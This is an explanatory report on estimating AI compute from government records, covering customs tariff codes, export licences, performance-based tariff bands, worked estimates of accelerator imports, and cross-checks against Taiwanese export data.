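# Using government administrative records to track AI compute

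## What AI compute is and which government records bear on it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Governments hold many records that bear on how much of it exists, where it is and how fast companies are adding more. Importers declare chips at customs, exporters apply for licences, and data-centre developers ask grid operators for the electricity to run the chips. Officials collect this information to charge tariffs, enforce export controls or plan power lines, but an analyst can reuse it to estimate compute.

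Many current figures for AI compute are private estimates. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, draws on financial reports, company disclosures and press coverage, and most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Government records might narrow that range, but only if the analyst first decides what to count, because "AI compute" can mean several quantities that differ by a fifth or more.

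### Chips, servers, racks and data centres

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of how states compete over AI, lists three families: graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and other custom chips. The US export rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) has a longer list that includes vision processors, text processors, and reprogrammable chips.

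Accelerators usually work in groups. A standard server for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, holds eight of them. Most chips of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation go into racks of 72, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. So "one unit" on a form could mean one accelerator, eight or 72. A data centre is a building full of such racks, with equipment to power and cool them.

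Even "one chip" is ambiguous, because each Nvidia Blackwell package contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, he was counting dies. The usual method counts packages, which gives 3 million.

### Made, delivered, installed, in use

The number of chips a company makes in a year can differ from the number it sells. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to its annual report. Growth rates in the same report imply that it made about 25,000 in 2024 and sold about 39,000, presumably by selling from inventory.

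The gap between delivery and operation is larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates cumulative sales at the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses mixed chips as a number of H100s. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A short delay matters this much only because sales are growing so fast that the latest quarter is a large share of all sales to date. The delay also varies over time. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year.

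Even a perfect count of installed accelerators would not show how they are used. A powered chip may sit idle, or it may do work that has little to do with the AI systems a policymaker has in mind. According to outside estimates, Meta was splitting its chips about evenly in mid-2025 between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five best-resourced AI developers together had access to less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

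### The stock identity

Two more terms help here. The stock is what a country has at a date, and the flow is what it adds or removes over a period. One identity connects them:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + M_t + P_t - X_t - R_t$$

$S_t$ is the stock at the end of the period and $S_{t-1}$ is the stock at the end of the previous period. $M_t$ is imports, $P_t$ domestic production, $X_t$ exports and $R_t$ retirements. Every term has to be in the same unit.

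Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 accelerators, imports 60,000, makes 10,000, exports 15,000 and retires 5,000. It ends the year with 150,000. If 20,000 of the imports came in the last few weeks and are still in boxes, only 130,000 are installed. If an analyst missed a fifth of the imports because they entered under an unexpected tariff code, the estimate of the year-end total would be 138,000, which is 8% too low. Forgetting retirements would cause a smaller error in this example, giving an estimate of 155,000, about 3% too high.

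Customs entries can supply the import term. Each entry gives a tariff code, country of origin, port, declared value and quantity, according to AI Analytics' *Census Foreign Trade Statistics*. Choosing which codes to count is hard. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that the economist Michael Waugh found 645 US product codes highly relevant to AI, with $379 billion of imports under them in 2025. Those codes include refined copper and cooling equipment, so the total measures the AI construction boom in dollars and can't be used as a count of accelerators.

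Export filings and licences can supply the export term, provided the analyst includes re-exports, which are goods that enter a country and leave again unchanged. Waugh also thinks some AI-related goods cross the US–Mexico border more than once. A chip might go to Mexico as a component and return inside a server. The identity still holds if the analyst counts the chip on both crossings, but an analyst who tracks only servers would record a new accelerator each time a chip returned.

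Government records cover production and retirements least well. A chip that goes from a domestic factory to a domestic data centre crosses no border and leaves no customs record, so the analyst has to use company reports or a survey of manufacturers. Owners generally file nothing when they switch off an old chip. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at probably three to six years and leaves retirements out of its totals, on the grounds that the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock. That seems reasonable while growth is this fast, but it would become less accurate if growth slowed.

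An error in the starting figure also matters less when the stock grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If a national stock triples each year for two years, a starting figure that was 50% too high inflates the final total by less than 6%.

### Units

Counting chips is simplest, and it treats a weak chip and a strong one as equals. Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure, corrects for that:

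$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations, though manufacturers' data sheets usually include the doubling already. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Nvidia's H200 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the same figure. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the rule uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

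The H100-equivalent is an easier unit to picture. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, treat about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as equal to one H100. They also cite a cost to Amazon of around $4,000 per Trainium2, against a price above $20,000 for an H100. Take one data centre with 120,000 Trainium2 chips and another with 100,000 H100s:

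| Unit | 120,000 Trainium2 | 100,000 H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Purchase cost | about $0.5 billion | over $2 billion |

The Trainium2 site has more chips than the other site but lower overall performance. Measured in dollars, the unit that works best in trade statistics, it appears less than a quarter as large.

Real fleets show the same effect. Analysts estimated that in 2024 Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s, a chip it weakened to comply with export controls on China. Two of the higher estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910B that year were 450,000 chips. Nvidia's fleet was more than twice the size of Huawei's by these estimates, but the two were almost equal in total TPP because each H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and each 910B has 5,120.

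TPP and H100-equivalents usually agree, but not always. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 reportedly does 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 5,520, which puts it ahead of the 910B. (A Bernstein report gives it a TPP of only 4,493, so the published specifications are uncertain.) The order reverses on 8-bit operations, where Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590 at 0.26 of an H100 and its totals for the 910B imply about 0.35. Neither unit accounts for memory. The rule that relaxed US policy on some chip exports to China in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) set a TPP limit of 21,000 and a separate limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

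Megawatts of IT capacity measure the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Megawatts are hard to avoid because grid and energy records use them, but the amount of computing per megawatt rises as chips improve. OpenAI's data-centre power grew about 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period. Converting a site's power into a number of chips therefore requires knowing which chips it contains.

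### Located in a country, or controlled from it

The stock identity gives the number of accelerators inside a country's border, whoever owns them. Suppose foreign cloud companies own 40,000 of the 150,000 accelerators in the example, and the country's firms keep 30,000 abroad. The country then hosts 150,000 accelerators, but its firms own 140,000. A grid planner needs the first figure, while someone studying the reach of national companies needs the second.

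*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in the paper's dataset, and China about 15%. According to the study, a machine's location does not establish who owns it or who can use it, since many machines are available through the cloud and some belong to companies headquartered in other countries.

The company using AI chips may rent them rather than own them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) distinguishes hardware vendors, cloud providers that own data centres, and AI software firms that need the capacity, though it notes that these groups often overlap. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The chips kept the same location and owner, so a customs entry or an electricity meter would not show the change in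 user.

Export licensing is unusual in covering both where chips go and who controls the recipient. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the strict review for advanced chips applies to shipments to China, and to shipments anywhere else if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. A licence file can therefore link a data centre in one country to a parent company in another, at least for chips that need a licence.

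### How an administrative record differs from a survey

In a survey, a statistician decides what to ask and whom. The UN Statistics Division (2025) distinguishes a sample survey, which covers part of a population, from a census, which covers all of it. An administrative record contains information that a programme collected in order to run, and statisticians use it afterwards.

Reusing existing records is cheaper than collecting new data. *Using Administrative and Secondary Sources for Official Statistics* (2011), a handbook from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, compares the cost of population censuses around 2000. Finland built its census entirely from existing records for €0.20 a person, while the United Kingdom sent out questionnaires and paid €6.20. Administrative records also tend to cover nearly everyone subject to the rule they were collected under, which a sample can't do.

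Export records omit chips and shipments that the rules don't cover. US exporters must file export information for most shipments worth more than $2,500 and for every shipment that needs a licence, so many small shipments leave no filing. The 2023 chip rule excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, including many gaming cards. A chip that an American company buys and keeps in the United States needs no export licence, however powerful it is.

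The definitions used in administrative records can change for reasons unrelated to measurement. In *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data*, the statistician David Hand gives the example of unemployment benefits. If the government changes who qualifies, the series jumps even though the labour market hasn't changed. He also notes that police records and the crime survey for England and Wales have sometimes shown crime moving in opposite directions because they define it differently. A new TPP threshold could produce the same kind of break in a series of chip licences as a change in benefit rules does in unemployment figures.

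A series of records can also end. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, the US government's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 required companies to report certain large orders once they reached a cumulative TPP of 253 million. That is about 16,000 H200s. The reports would have made a useful series, but AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, now lists the rule as defunct. Access to records can also end without a change in the law. UNECE recounts that Slovenia's statistical office temporarily lost its supply of employment data after a new minister took over.

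### The main records

The table below sets out the main US records. "Buildout" means capacity that is planned, approved or under construction but not yet running. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, requires licence applicants to name the end user and state the quantity, price and total TPP of advanced AI chips. It also asks for a purchase order and generally caps the licence at the amount ordered, so the licence gives an upper limit on shipments, which may never happen. Electricity statistics fit the definition of an administrative record only loosely, since the Energy Information Administration (EIA) gathers much of its data through compulsory surveys.

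| Record | Event that creates it | Who holds it | Unit | Delay | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs entry | An importer brings goods into the country | Customs and Border Protection; the Census Bureau compiles totals | Dollars, plus a quantity in the tariff code's own unit | One to two months for public totals | Flow |
| Export filing | An exporter ships goods above the value threshold, or goods that need a licence | Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection | Dollars, plus a quantity for many goods | One to two months for public totals | Flow |
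| Export licence | An exporter asks permission to ship | BIS | Chips, dollars and TPP | Precedes the shipment; few details become public | Ceiling on a future flow |
| Grid connection request | A developer asks for power at a site | Utilities and grid operators | Megawatts | Often years ahead of operation | Buildout |
| Electricity statistics | A power company files a periodic return | EIA | Megawatt-hours | About two months for monthly totals, longer for annual detail | Use, and indirectly the installed stock |
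| Cloud customer record | A customer opens or changes an account | Cloud providers; officials need a reporting rule or a legal demand to see it | Customers; chip-hours if billing data comes with it | Immediate for the provider | Use |
| Procurement notice | An agency invites bids or awards a contract | The purchasing agency and federal contract databases | Mostly dollars | Days to months | Flow of public purchases |

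## Counting accelerators from customs records

Customs records are a natural place to start for the United States because most of its chips come from abroad. The country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires, according to the presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). Most accelerators therefore probably cross the border at least once, and an importer files an entry each time. But the importer doesn't have to write "AI accelerator" on the entry, so the analyst has to infer it from a tariff code, a value and a quantity.

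### From an entry to a published total

More than 200 customs administrations use the same first six digits in their tariff codes, and many of them add two to four digits of their own (*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, 2026). In the US number 8471.50.0150, 84 is the chapter for machinery, 8471 is the heading for computers and related units, and 8471.50 is the subheading for processing units. The last four digits are specific to the United States, so a British or Taiwanese record can match an American one on the first six digits at most.

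The Census Bureau adds up all entries with the same code, country, port and month, then publishes their total value and quantity in its monthly statistics, according to AI Analytics' *CBP US Trade Statistics*. The statistics omit importers' names because individual filings are confidential. The published value excludes international freight and insurance, so an analyst estimating the number of accelerators should divide it by a unit price that also excludes them.

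The bureau publishes two versions of the import series. "General imports" counts goods when they arrive, and "imports for consumption" counts them when they clear customs, which can be months later if they sit in a bonded warehouse. An analyst who switches between the two can count a server twice or miss it. General imports seem better for estimating what is in the country, though some of those goods leave again without clearing customs.

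There are two ways to get from a published total to a number of accelerators, $N$:

$$N = \frac{V \times a}{p} \qquad \text{or} \qquad N = Q \times s \times k$$

On the left, $V$ is the import value under the chosen codes, $a$ is the share of that value that is AI hardware, and $p$ is the value per accelerator. On the right, $Q$ is the number of units, $s$ is the share of units that contain accelerators, and $k$ is the average number of accelerators in each of those units. The published statistics include only $V$ and $Q$, so the analyst has to estimate the other four variables.

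### No code means "AI accelerator"

AI hardware enters the United States mainly under four six-digit codes, and all four also cover a lot of other equipment.

| Code | What it covers | AI goods | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers, trays and whole racks | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator units that don't fit the neighbouring codes | Control and adapter units |
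| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards | Gaming graphics cards, other components |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips, before anyone mounts them on a board | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

Nvidia puts its complete AI servers under customs code 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

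An importer who is unsure how to classify a product can ask customs for a ruling, and these rulings show that the number of units recorded can differ greatly from the number of accelerators. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) concerns Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that the manufacturer Pegatron wanted to import from Mexico. The rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, along with cooling, power and networking equipment. Customs agreed with the importer that the whole rack belongs under 8471.50.0150, so one recorded unit can contain 72 accelerators. Trays shipped separately also fall under 8471.50, so the same 72 accelerators would then be recorded as 18 units.

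Three days later, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026) put a Dell PowerEdge R7625, which the importer described as a database and data-processing server, under the same ten-digit number. So 100 units recorded under 8471.50.0150 could contain 7,200 accelerators, 400, or none.

Customs officials classify some AI machines as parts. SambaNova, an AI chip company, asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection to classify a chassis that plugs into a host server and speeds up machine learning. *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) placed it under tariff code 8473.30. Officials then had to reissue the ruling because they had misstated the number of accelerators in the chassis, which was two. An analyst working from a one-line product description could easily make the same mistake.

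Code 8542.31.0040, which is specifically for GPUs, looks the most promising. It is one of 13 ten-digit lines under 8542.31 in Tandom's *Processors and controllers, whether or not combined with memories, converters*. But it covers only bare chips. GPUs that arrive on a board or inside a server, as most data-centre GPUs seem to, come in under a different code. The line also includes GPUs for laptops and games, and presumably leaves out Google's TPUs.

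### Waugh's wider set of codes

An analyst could avoid choosing among these codes by counting everything that goes into an AI data centre, as *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) does. According to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), the project began because Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, kept asking why trade with Mexico hadn't fallen despite the new tariffs.

Waugh had a large language model rate 18,364 ten-digit product codes as high, medium or low in relevance to AI, using industry descriptions as a cross-reference. The model also explained each rating. Language models tend to invent tariff codes when they generate them from memory, but Waugh's model only had to sort existing codes. Horwich reports that Waugh got similar results when he varied the prompt and when he used a coarser matching method without a language model.

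By this measure, AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these goods had grown 73% since 2023, while other imports had grown 3%. The difference in growth is probably more informative than the share. If AI-related imports had also grown by 3%, they would have been about 40% smaller in 2025, which suggests that the AI boom accounts for roughly 9% of US imports. The boom has continued since then. *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links the record $365 billion of goods imports in October 2026 to the push for AI.

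Waugh, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026), writes that computer hardware is only about half of the category. The rest includes power and cooling equipment, so converting the category's full value into chips would greatly overstate their number. US goods imports exceed $3 trillion a year, so the category's 23% share is at least $690 billion. At $30,000 per accelerator, that would be 23 million accelerators in one year, more than the total of about 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were sold worldwide through the end of 2025.

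That $690 billion is also far above the $379 billion Horwich gives for AI-related imports in 2025. The lower figure presumably covers a narrower set of goods, so Waugh's percentages are safer to rely on than the dollar total.

### A worked example

US imports under heading 8471 totaled $251.0 billion in 2025, up 79% from 2024, according to Opportimes (2026). The heading includes laptops and ordinary servers, so the next step is to estimate what share is AI hardware.

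The growth in imports gives a rough estimate of AI servers' share. Imports must have been about $140 billion in 2024, so they rose by about $111 billion in 2025, which is 44% of the 2025 total. If AI servers accounted for the whole increase, they made up at least 44% of imports in 2025. But companies were also replacing ordinary equipment that year, so the true share could be lower. The example below uses shares of 30% and 60%.

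The low price is $27,000, the reference price for an Nvidia H200 in SoftwareSeni's *AI chip tariffs and semiconductor geopolitics*. The high price is $34,000, the average value per chip of about 136,000 Nvidia chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported into Malaysia and Indonesia, based on customs figures that Thairath reports.

| AI share of imports | Value per month | Accelerators at $27,000 | Accelerators at $34,000 |
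|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6.3 billion | 232,000 | 185,000 |
| 60% | $12.6 billion | 465,000 | 369,000 |

The estimates range from 185,000 to 465,000 accelerators a month, a factor of 2.5, which is wider than most of Epoch AI's ranges. The AI share causes more of the spread than the price does. The highest estimate would mean 5.6 million accelerators a year, which looks too high given that Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell packages worldwide through October 2025. However, TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and older Nvidia models would add to that number.

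Both prices are probably too low for a full rack, because the declared value of a GB300 NVL72 covers 36 CPUs, memory, cooling and networking as well as the 72 GPUs. If the extra equipment raises the value per accelerator by 50%, every count in the table falls by a third. Trainium2 servers would raise the estimate, since their chips are much cheaper.

Starting from code 8471.50.0150 instead of all of heading 8471 would help because it excludes laptops. The analyst could then look at the average value per unit, but this can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 racks enter in a month at $2.45 million each, along with 99,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each. The published total would be 100,000 units worth $3.44 billion, or $34,400 per unit. The analyst could mistake these for 100,000 single accelerators, when there are actually 72,000, all in the 1,000 racks. Splitting the total by country and port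 might separate the racks from the ordinary servers, since different factories make them.

Monthly figures also fluctuate, so a three-month average is safer. Imports of computers rose by $6.9 billion between June and July 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). If all of that increase were AI hardware, it would equal about 200,000 accelerators at $34,000 each, more than the table's lowest estimate for an entire month.

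### A tariff heading that uses chip performance

In January 2026 the US government created a tariff heading that depends on a chip's performance. Heading 9903.79.01 adds a 25% duty to some goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The importer reports it alongside the ordinary code. The duty applies to a chip, or anything containing one, that falls within either of two bands defined in the Federal Register:

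- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

These bands are narrow enough to identify individual products. The table applies them to five chips, using specifications from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

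| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | just over 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H100 matches the H200 on TPP, but its memory is too slow. The B300 has a TPP of 54,000 because it does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and TPP multiplies that rate by the bit length. Tom's Hardware gives the MI325X a TPP of exactly 20,800, which is just outside the upper band, but it seems to have rounded the chip's speed down.

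White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) infers that the government designed the tariff's bands to cover H200s and MI325Xs bound for China. Under the new export policy, these chips must enter the United States for testing before they go to Chinese buyers, and the government collects a 25% duty on them.

Importers of H200s or MI325Xs for use in the United States can avoid the duty by declaring one of seven other headings. Heading 9903.79.03 is for US data centres, meaning facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. The other six are for repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, industrial uses and the public sector. Importers declare all other goods under the three codes in heading 9903.79.02, which carries no extra duty.

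An analyst inside the government could use these declarations to get a fairly good count of H200s and MI325Xs, along with their intended uses. The duty alone would give a rough count: at $27,000 per H200, the duty is $6,750 a chip, so $675 million in duty would mean about 100,000 H200s. Not all of them would be bound for China, because a company putting H200s in a smaller data centre might not qualify for any exemption.

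The declarations give very little information about newer chips, since a rack of 72 B300-class GPUs and an ordinary Dell server both go under 9903.79.02. Importers report the value of the goods on the ordinary tariff code, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026). Getting a value for each use therefore requires linking the two codes on each entry, which is a problem for outside analysts. The declared uses may also be unreliable, since White & Case found no instructions on how importers should prove them.

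Small changes would turn this into a real count. The government could widen the bands to cover all advanced chips and set the duty at zero, and importers would then have to declare nearly every data-centre accelerator. Another option is a new ten-digit number for servers that contain accelerators. The committee described in USITC's *484(f) Committee* decides on requests for such numbers, and applicants can resubmit denied requests. A new number would still need a rule requiring importers to report accelerators, not just servers.

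### Double counts and misclassification

Mexico supplied $89.9 billion of US imports under heading 8471 in 2025, slightly more than Taiwan's $85.5 billion, but many of the machines from Mexico probably contain Taiwanese electronics. In the GB300 case, workers in Mexico put Taiwanese trays into racks and added cooling, power and networking. Customs decided that this didn't change the trays enough to make the rack Mexican, so its origin for trade-remedy duties was Taiwan. It still qualified for preferential treatment under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. The country listed in the statistics therefore doesn't reliably show where the accelerators came from, though this doesn't affect the total for all countries.

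Double counting does affect the total. Suppose a company imports 10,000 accelerators on boards under 8473.30, sends them to Mexico, and brings them back inside servers under 8471.50. Adding up imports under the two codes gives 20,000. There are two ways to fix this:

- Subtract the 10,000 that went to Mexico. This requires an estimate of how many accelerators are in US exports, which has all the same problems as the import estimate.
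- Count only complete servers. This gives the right answer here, but it misses boards that companies import and install in servers in the United States.

Counting complete servers and adding a separate estimate for those assembled in the US is probably better, because manufacturers can say how many servers they build.

Goods returning to the United States are easier to spot because importers can enter them under a special number in chapter 98, as in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification and country of origin of computer server cabinets* (2026). The cabinets in that ruling were empty, but the analyst could use the same chapter to find returning servers and remove them from the count. This only works when the importer claims chapter 98 treatment.

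Goods in transit also inflate the count. Chips that enter the US for testing before going to China count as imports, but they add nothing to the US stock once they leave. Tom's Hardware reports that shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half its shipments to the United States. If exporters used the whole allowance, imports of that chip could be up to 50% higher than the number that stayed.

Misclassification is harder to measure. Customs doesn't examine every code in detail, and a mistake that costs the government no duty may attract little attention. Counsel Stack's *Slip Op. 26-4* describes a court case in which a company entered four shipments as computer parts in late 2021, and customs automatically finalised them under the company's chosen code the following August. Product names can also mislead. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2024) ruled on a "server rack" that was actually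 a tape storage system and belonged under 8471.70.

### Checking imports against Taiwan's exports

Import figures can be checked against the exporting country's records. ING's *Taiwan's trade surplus nearly doubled in 2025 amid AI-driven demand* reports that Taiwan's exports were worth $640.7 billion in 2025 and that 30.9% of that went to the United States. That is about $198 billion, or an average of $16.5 billion a month. Exports to the United States grew by 78% that year, so December's should have been well above average, at about $21.2 billion if growth was steady.

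The United States recorded $24.7 billion of imports from Taiwan that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Imports More From Taiwan Than China for First Time in Decades* (2026). The gap is $3.5 billion, or 14% of the US figure. At $34,000 each, that would be about 100,000 accelerators.

The gap is not good evidence of hidden chips, because differences in timing and recording could explain it. Exports may have bunched at the end of the year, in which case the assumption of steady growth is wrong and Taiwan's actual December figure would close the gap. Some goods also leave Taiwan in one month and arrive in the United States in the next. And Taiwan counts a tray bound for a Mexican factory as an export to Mexico, while the US importer may list Taiwan as the finished rack's country of origin. This last difference could account for much of the gap, because Taiwan's exports to Mexico rose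 by 178% in 2025.

These figures cover all goods. Comparing only AI servers requires matching tariff codes, and countries don't always classify servers the same way. HMRC's *Information for ruling 600012079* (2024) puts a rack server under 8471.90 in the United Kingdom, while US customs put the Dell server under 8471.50. Comparing the two countries at six digits would show a gap even if both had counted every server. Comparing them at four digits avoids this but includes laptops again. Taiwan's public export data only go to four digits, according to Tom's Hardware.

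United Nations trade data don't help much because they combine Taiwan with other territories. GTAIC's *Taiwan Foreign Trade* instead uses the records of Taiwan's trading partners. That may be the best option for a global dataset, but it rules out a mirror comparison, since both sides would come from the same records.

The comparison is most useful for countries that publish less detail than the United States. SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025) uses Taiwanese customs data to put Malaysia's GPU imports at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. At the two prices used above, that would be 190,000 to 240,000 accelerators. Companies in Malaysia also send hardware on to other countries, so fewer may have stayed there. TrendForce (2025) cautions that tariff codes can't separate AI servers from basic laptops.

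### Tracing individual shipments

Shipment-level records avoid many of these problems because they can include the companies' names and a description of the product. Data companies such as ImportGenius and Panjiva collect and sell access to these records, though coverage varies by country.

The best-known use of customs records to track AI hardware is the investigation of Megaspeed. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used ImportGenius records to show that the company's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, mostly from the US branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to follow the imports through November 2025, and arrived at the totals of $4.6 billion and 136,000 chips used for the high price in the worked example. More than half were Blackwell chips, according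 to Thairath, a detail that monthly totals by tariff code could not have shown.

US officials compared the number of chips Megaspeed had imported with the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. The two didn't match, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. A mismatch like this could mean the chips were in storage, in data centres the company hadn't disclosed, or in another country. Shipment records also depend on shippers describing their goods honestly, and smugglers in other cases had misdeclared theirs.

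## Tracking exports through licence records

An export licence application lists the number of accelerators in a sale and the company that will use them, which public customs totals leave out. But companies apply only when the rules require a licence for that chip and buyer, and the US government changed those rules three times in 2026. Licence records are therefore useful for studying particular sales but, on their own, are a poor measure of trends.

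### What an application contains

An exporter applies online to BIS. The application covers:

- the item, with its export control classification number (ECCN)
- the quantity, unit price and total value
- the ultimate consignee, which is the company that receives the goods abroad
- the end user, which may be a different company
- the end use, such as training AI models in a particular data centre

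An ECCN is more useful than a tariff code here because it depends on a chip's performance. Advanced accelerators fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Some servers have other numbers, such as 5A992.z, because they include encryption features, so a search for only 3A090 and 4A090 would miss them.

The total TPP on the application helps to identify the chip model. For example, if an application lists 2,000 chips with a total TPP of 31,664,000, each chip has a TPP of 15,832, which matches both the H100 and the H200. An analyst would need the price or the memory specification to tell them apart.

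### From application to shipment

*Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how BIS then handles the application. BIS processes the application in its own unclassified database and refers it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State through a classified one. Each department recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to a dispute process, and BIS records the final decision.

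An analyst should work from the issued licence, because its terms can differ from what the departments agreed. Defense officials said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven specific licences, and BIS acknowledged doing so for five. Background reports on foreign buyers are in a third system that few Defense and Energy staff can open, so linking a licence to what officials know about the buyer takes some work even inside the government.

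Once BIS approves a licence, the exporter usually has four years to ship, in one consignment or many. The export filing for each shipment from the United States lists the licence number, quantity and value. BIS may later check that the buyer has the goods and uses them as promised. In fiscal year 2023, it processed 37,943 licence applications and made 1,509 end-use checks, some of them before approval. Both figures cover everything BIS licenses, including firearms, so they don't show how often officials check on accelerators.

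### Why approvals overstate deliveries

Suppose BIS approves four licences in a year:

| Licence | Accelerators approved | Exported by year-end | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 40,000 | None |
| B | 35,000 | 12,000 | The rest will ship next year |
| C | 25,000 | 0 | The buyer switched to another server maker |
| D | 25,000 | 20,000 | New server maker, same order as C; the rest will ship next year |
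| Total | 125,000 | 72,000 | |

The approved total is 74% higher than actual exports. Part of the gap is due to approved exports that have not shipped yet. But licence C will never lead to a shipment, and because it covers the same order as licence D, the total includes that order twice.

The buyer's government can also block a sale that the US government allows. The United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Any H20 licences BIS granted at that point would have been a poor guide to deliveries.

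To correct the total, the analyst groups export filings by licence number and adds up the quantities, checking that they use the same unit. If the exporter recorded licence B's 12,000 accelerators as 1,500 eight-chip servers, adding the raw quantities gives 61,500 instead of 72,000. The licence describes the item, so it should usually show how many accelerators each server contains. Filings with a missing or mistyped licence number won't be matched to the right licence, though the analyst can look for them by exporter, buyer and ECCN.

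This matching works only for goods that leave from the United States. US export controls also apply to many chips made abroad, so a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can require a BIS licence without producing a US export filing. Since Taiwan makes so much of the hardware, this gap could be large. To cover these shipments, the analyst would need customs data from the destination or the companies' own shipping records, which companies must keep for five years.

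### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

BIS used to presume that it would deny licences to send chips like the H200 to China. On January 15, 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In return, exporters have to supply much more information.

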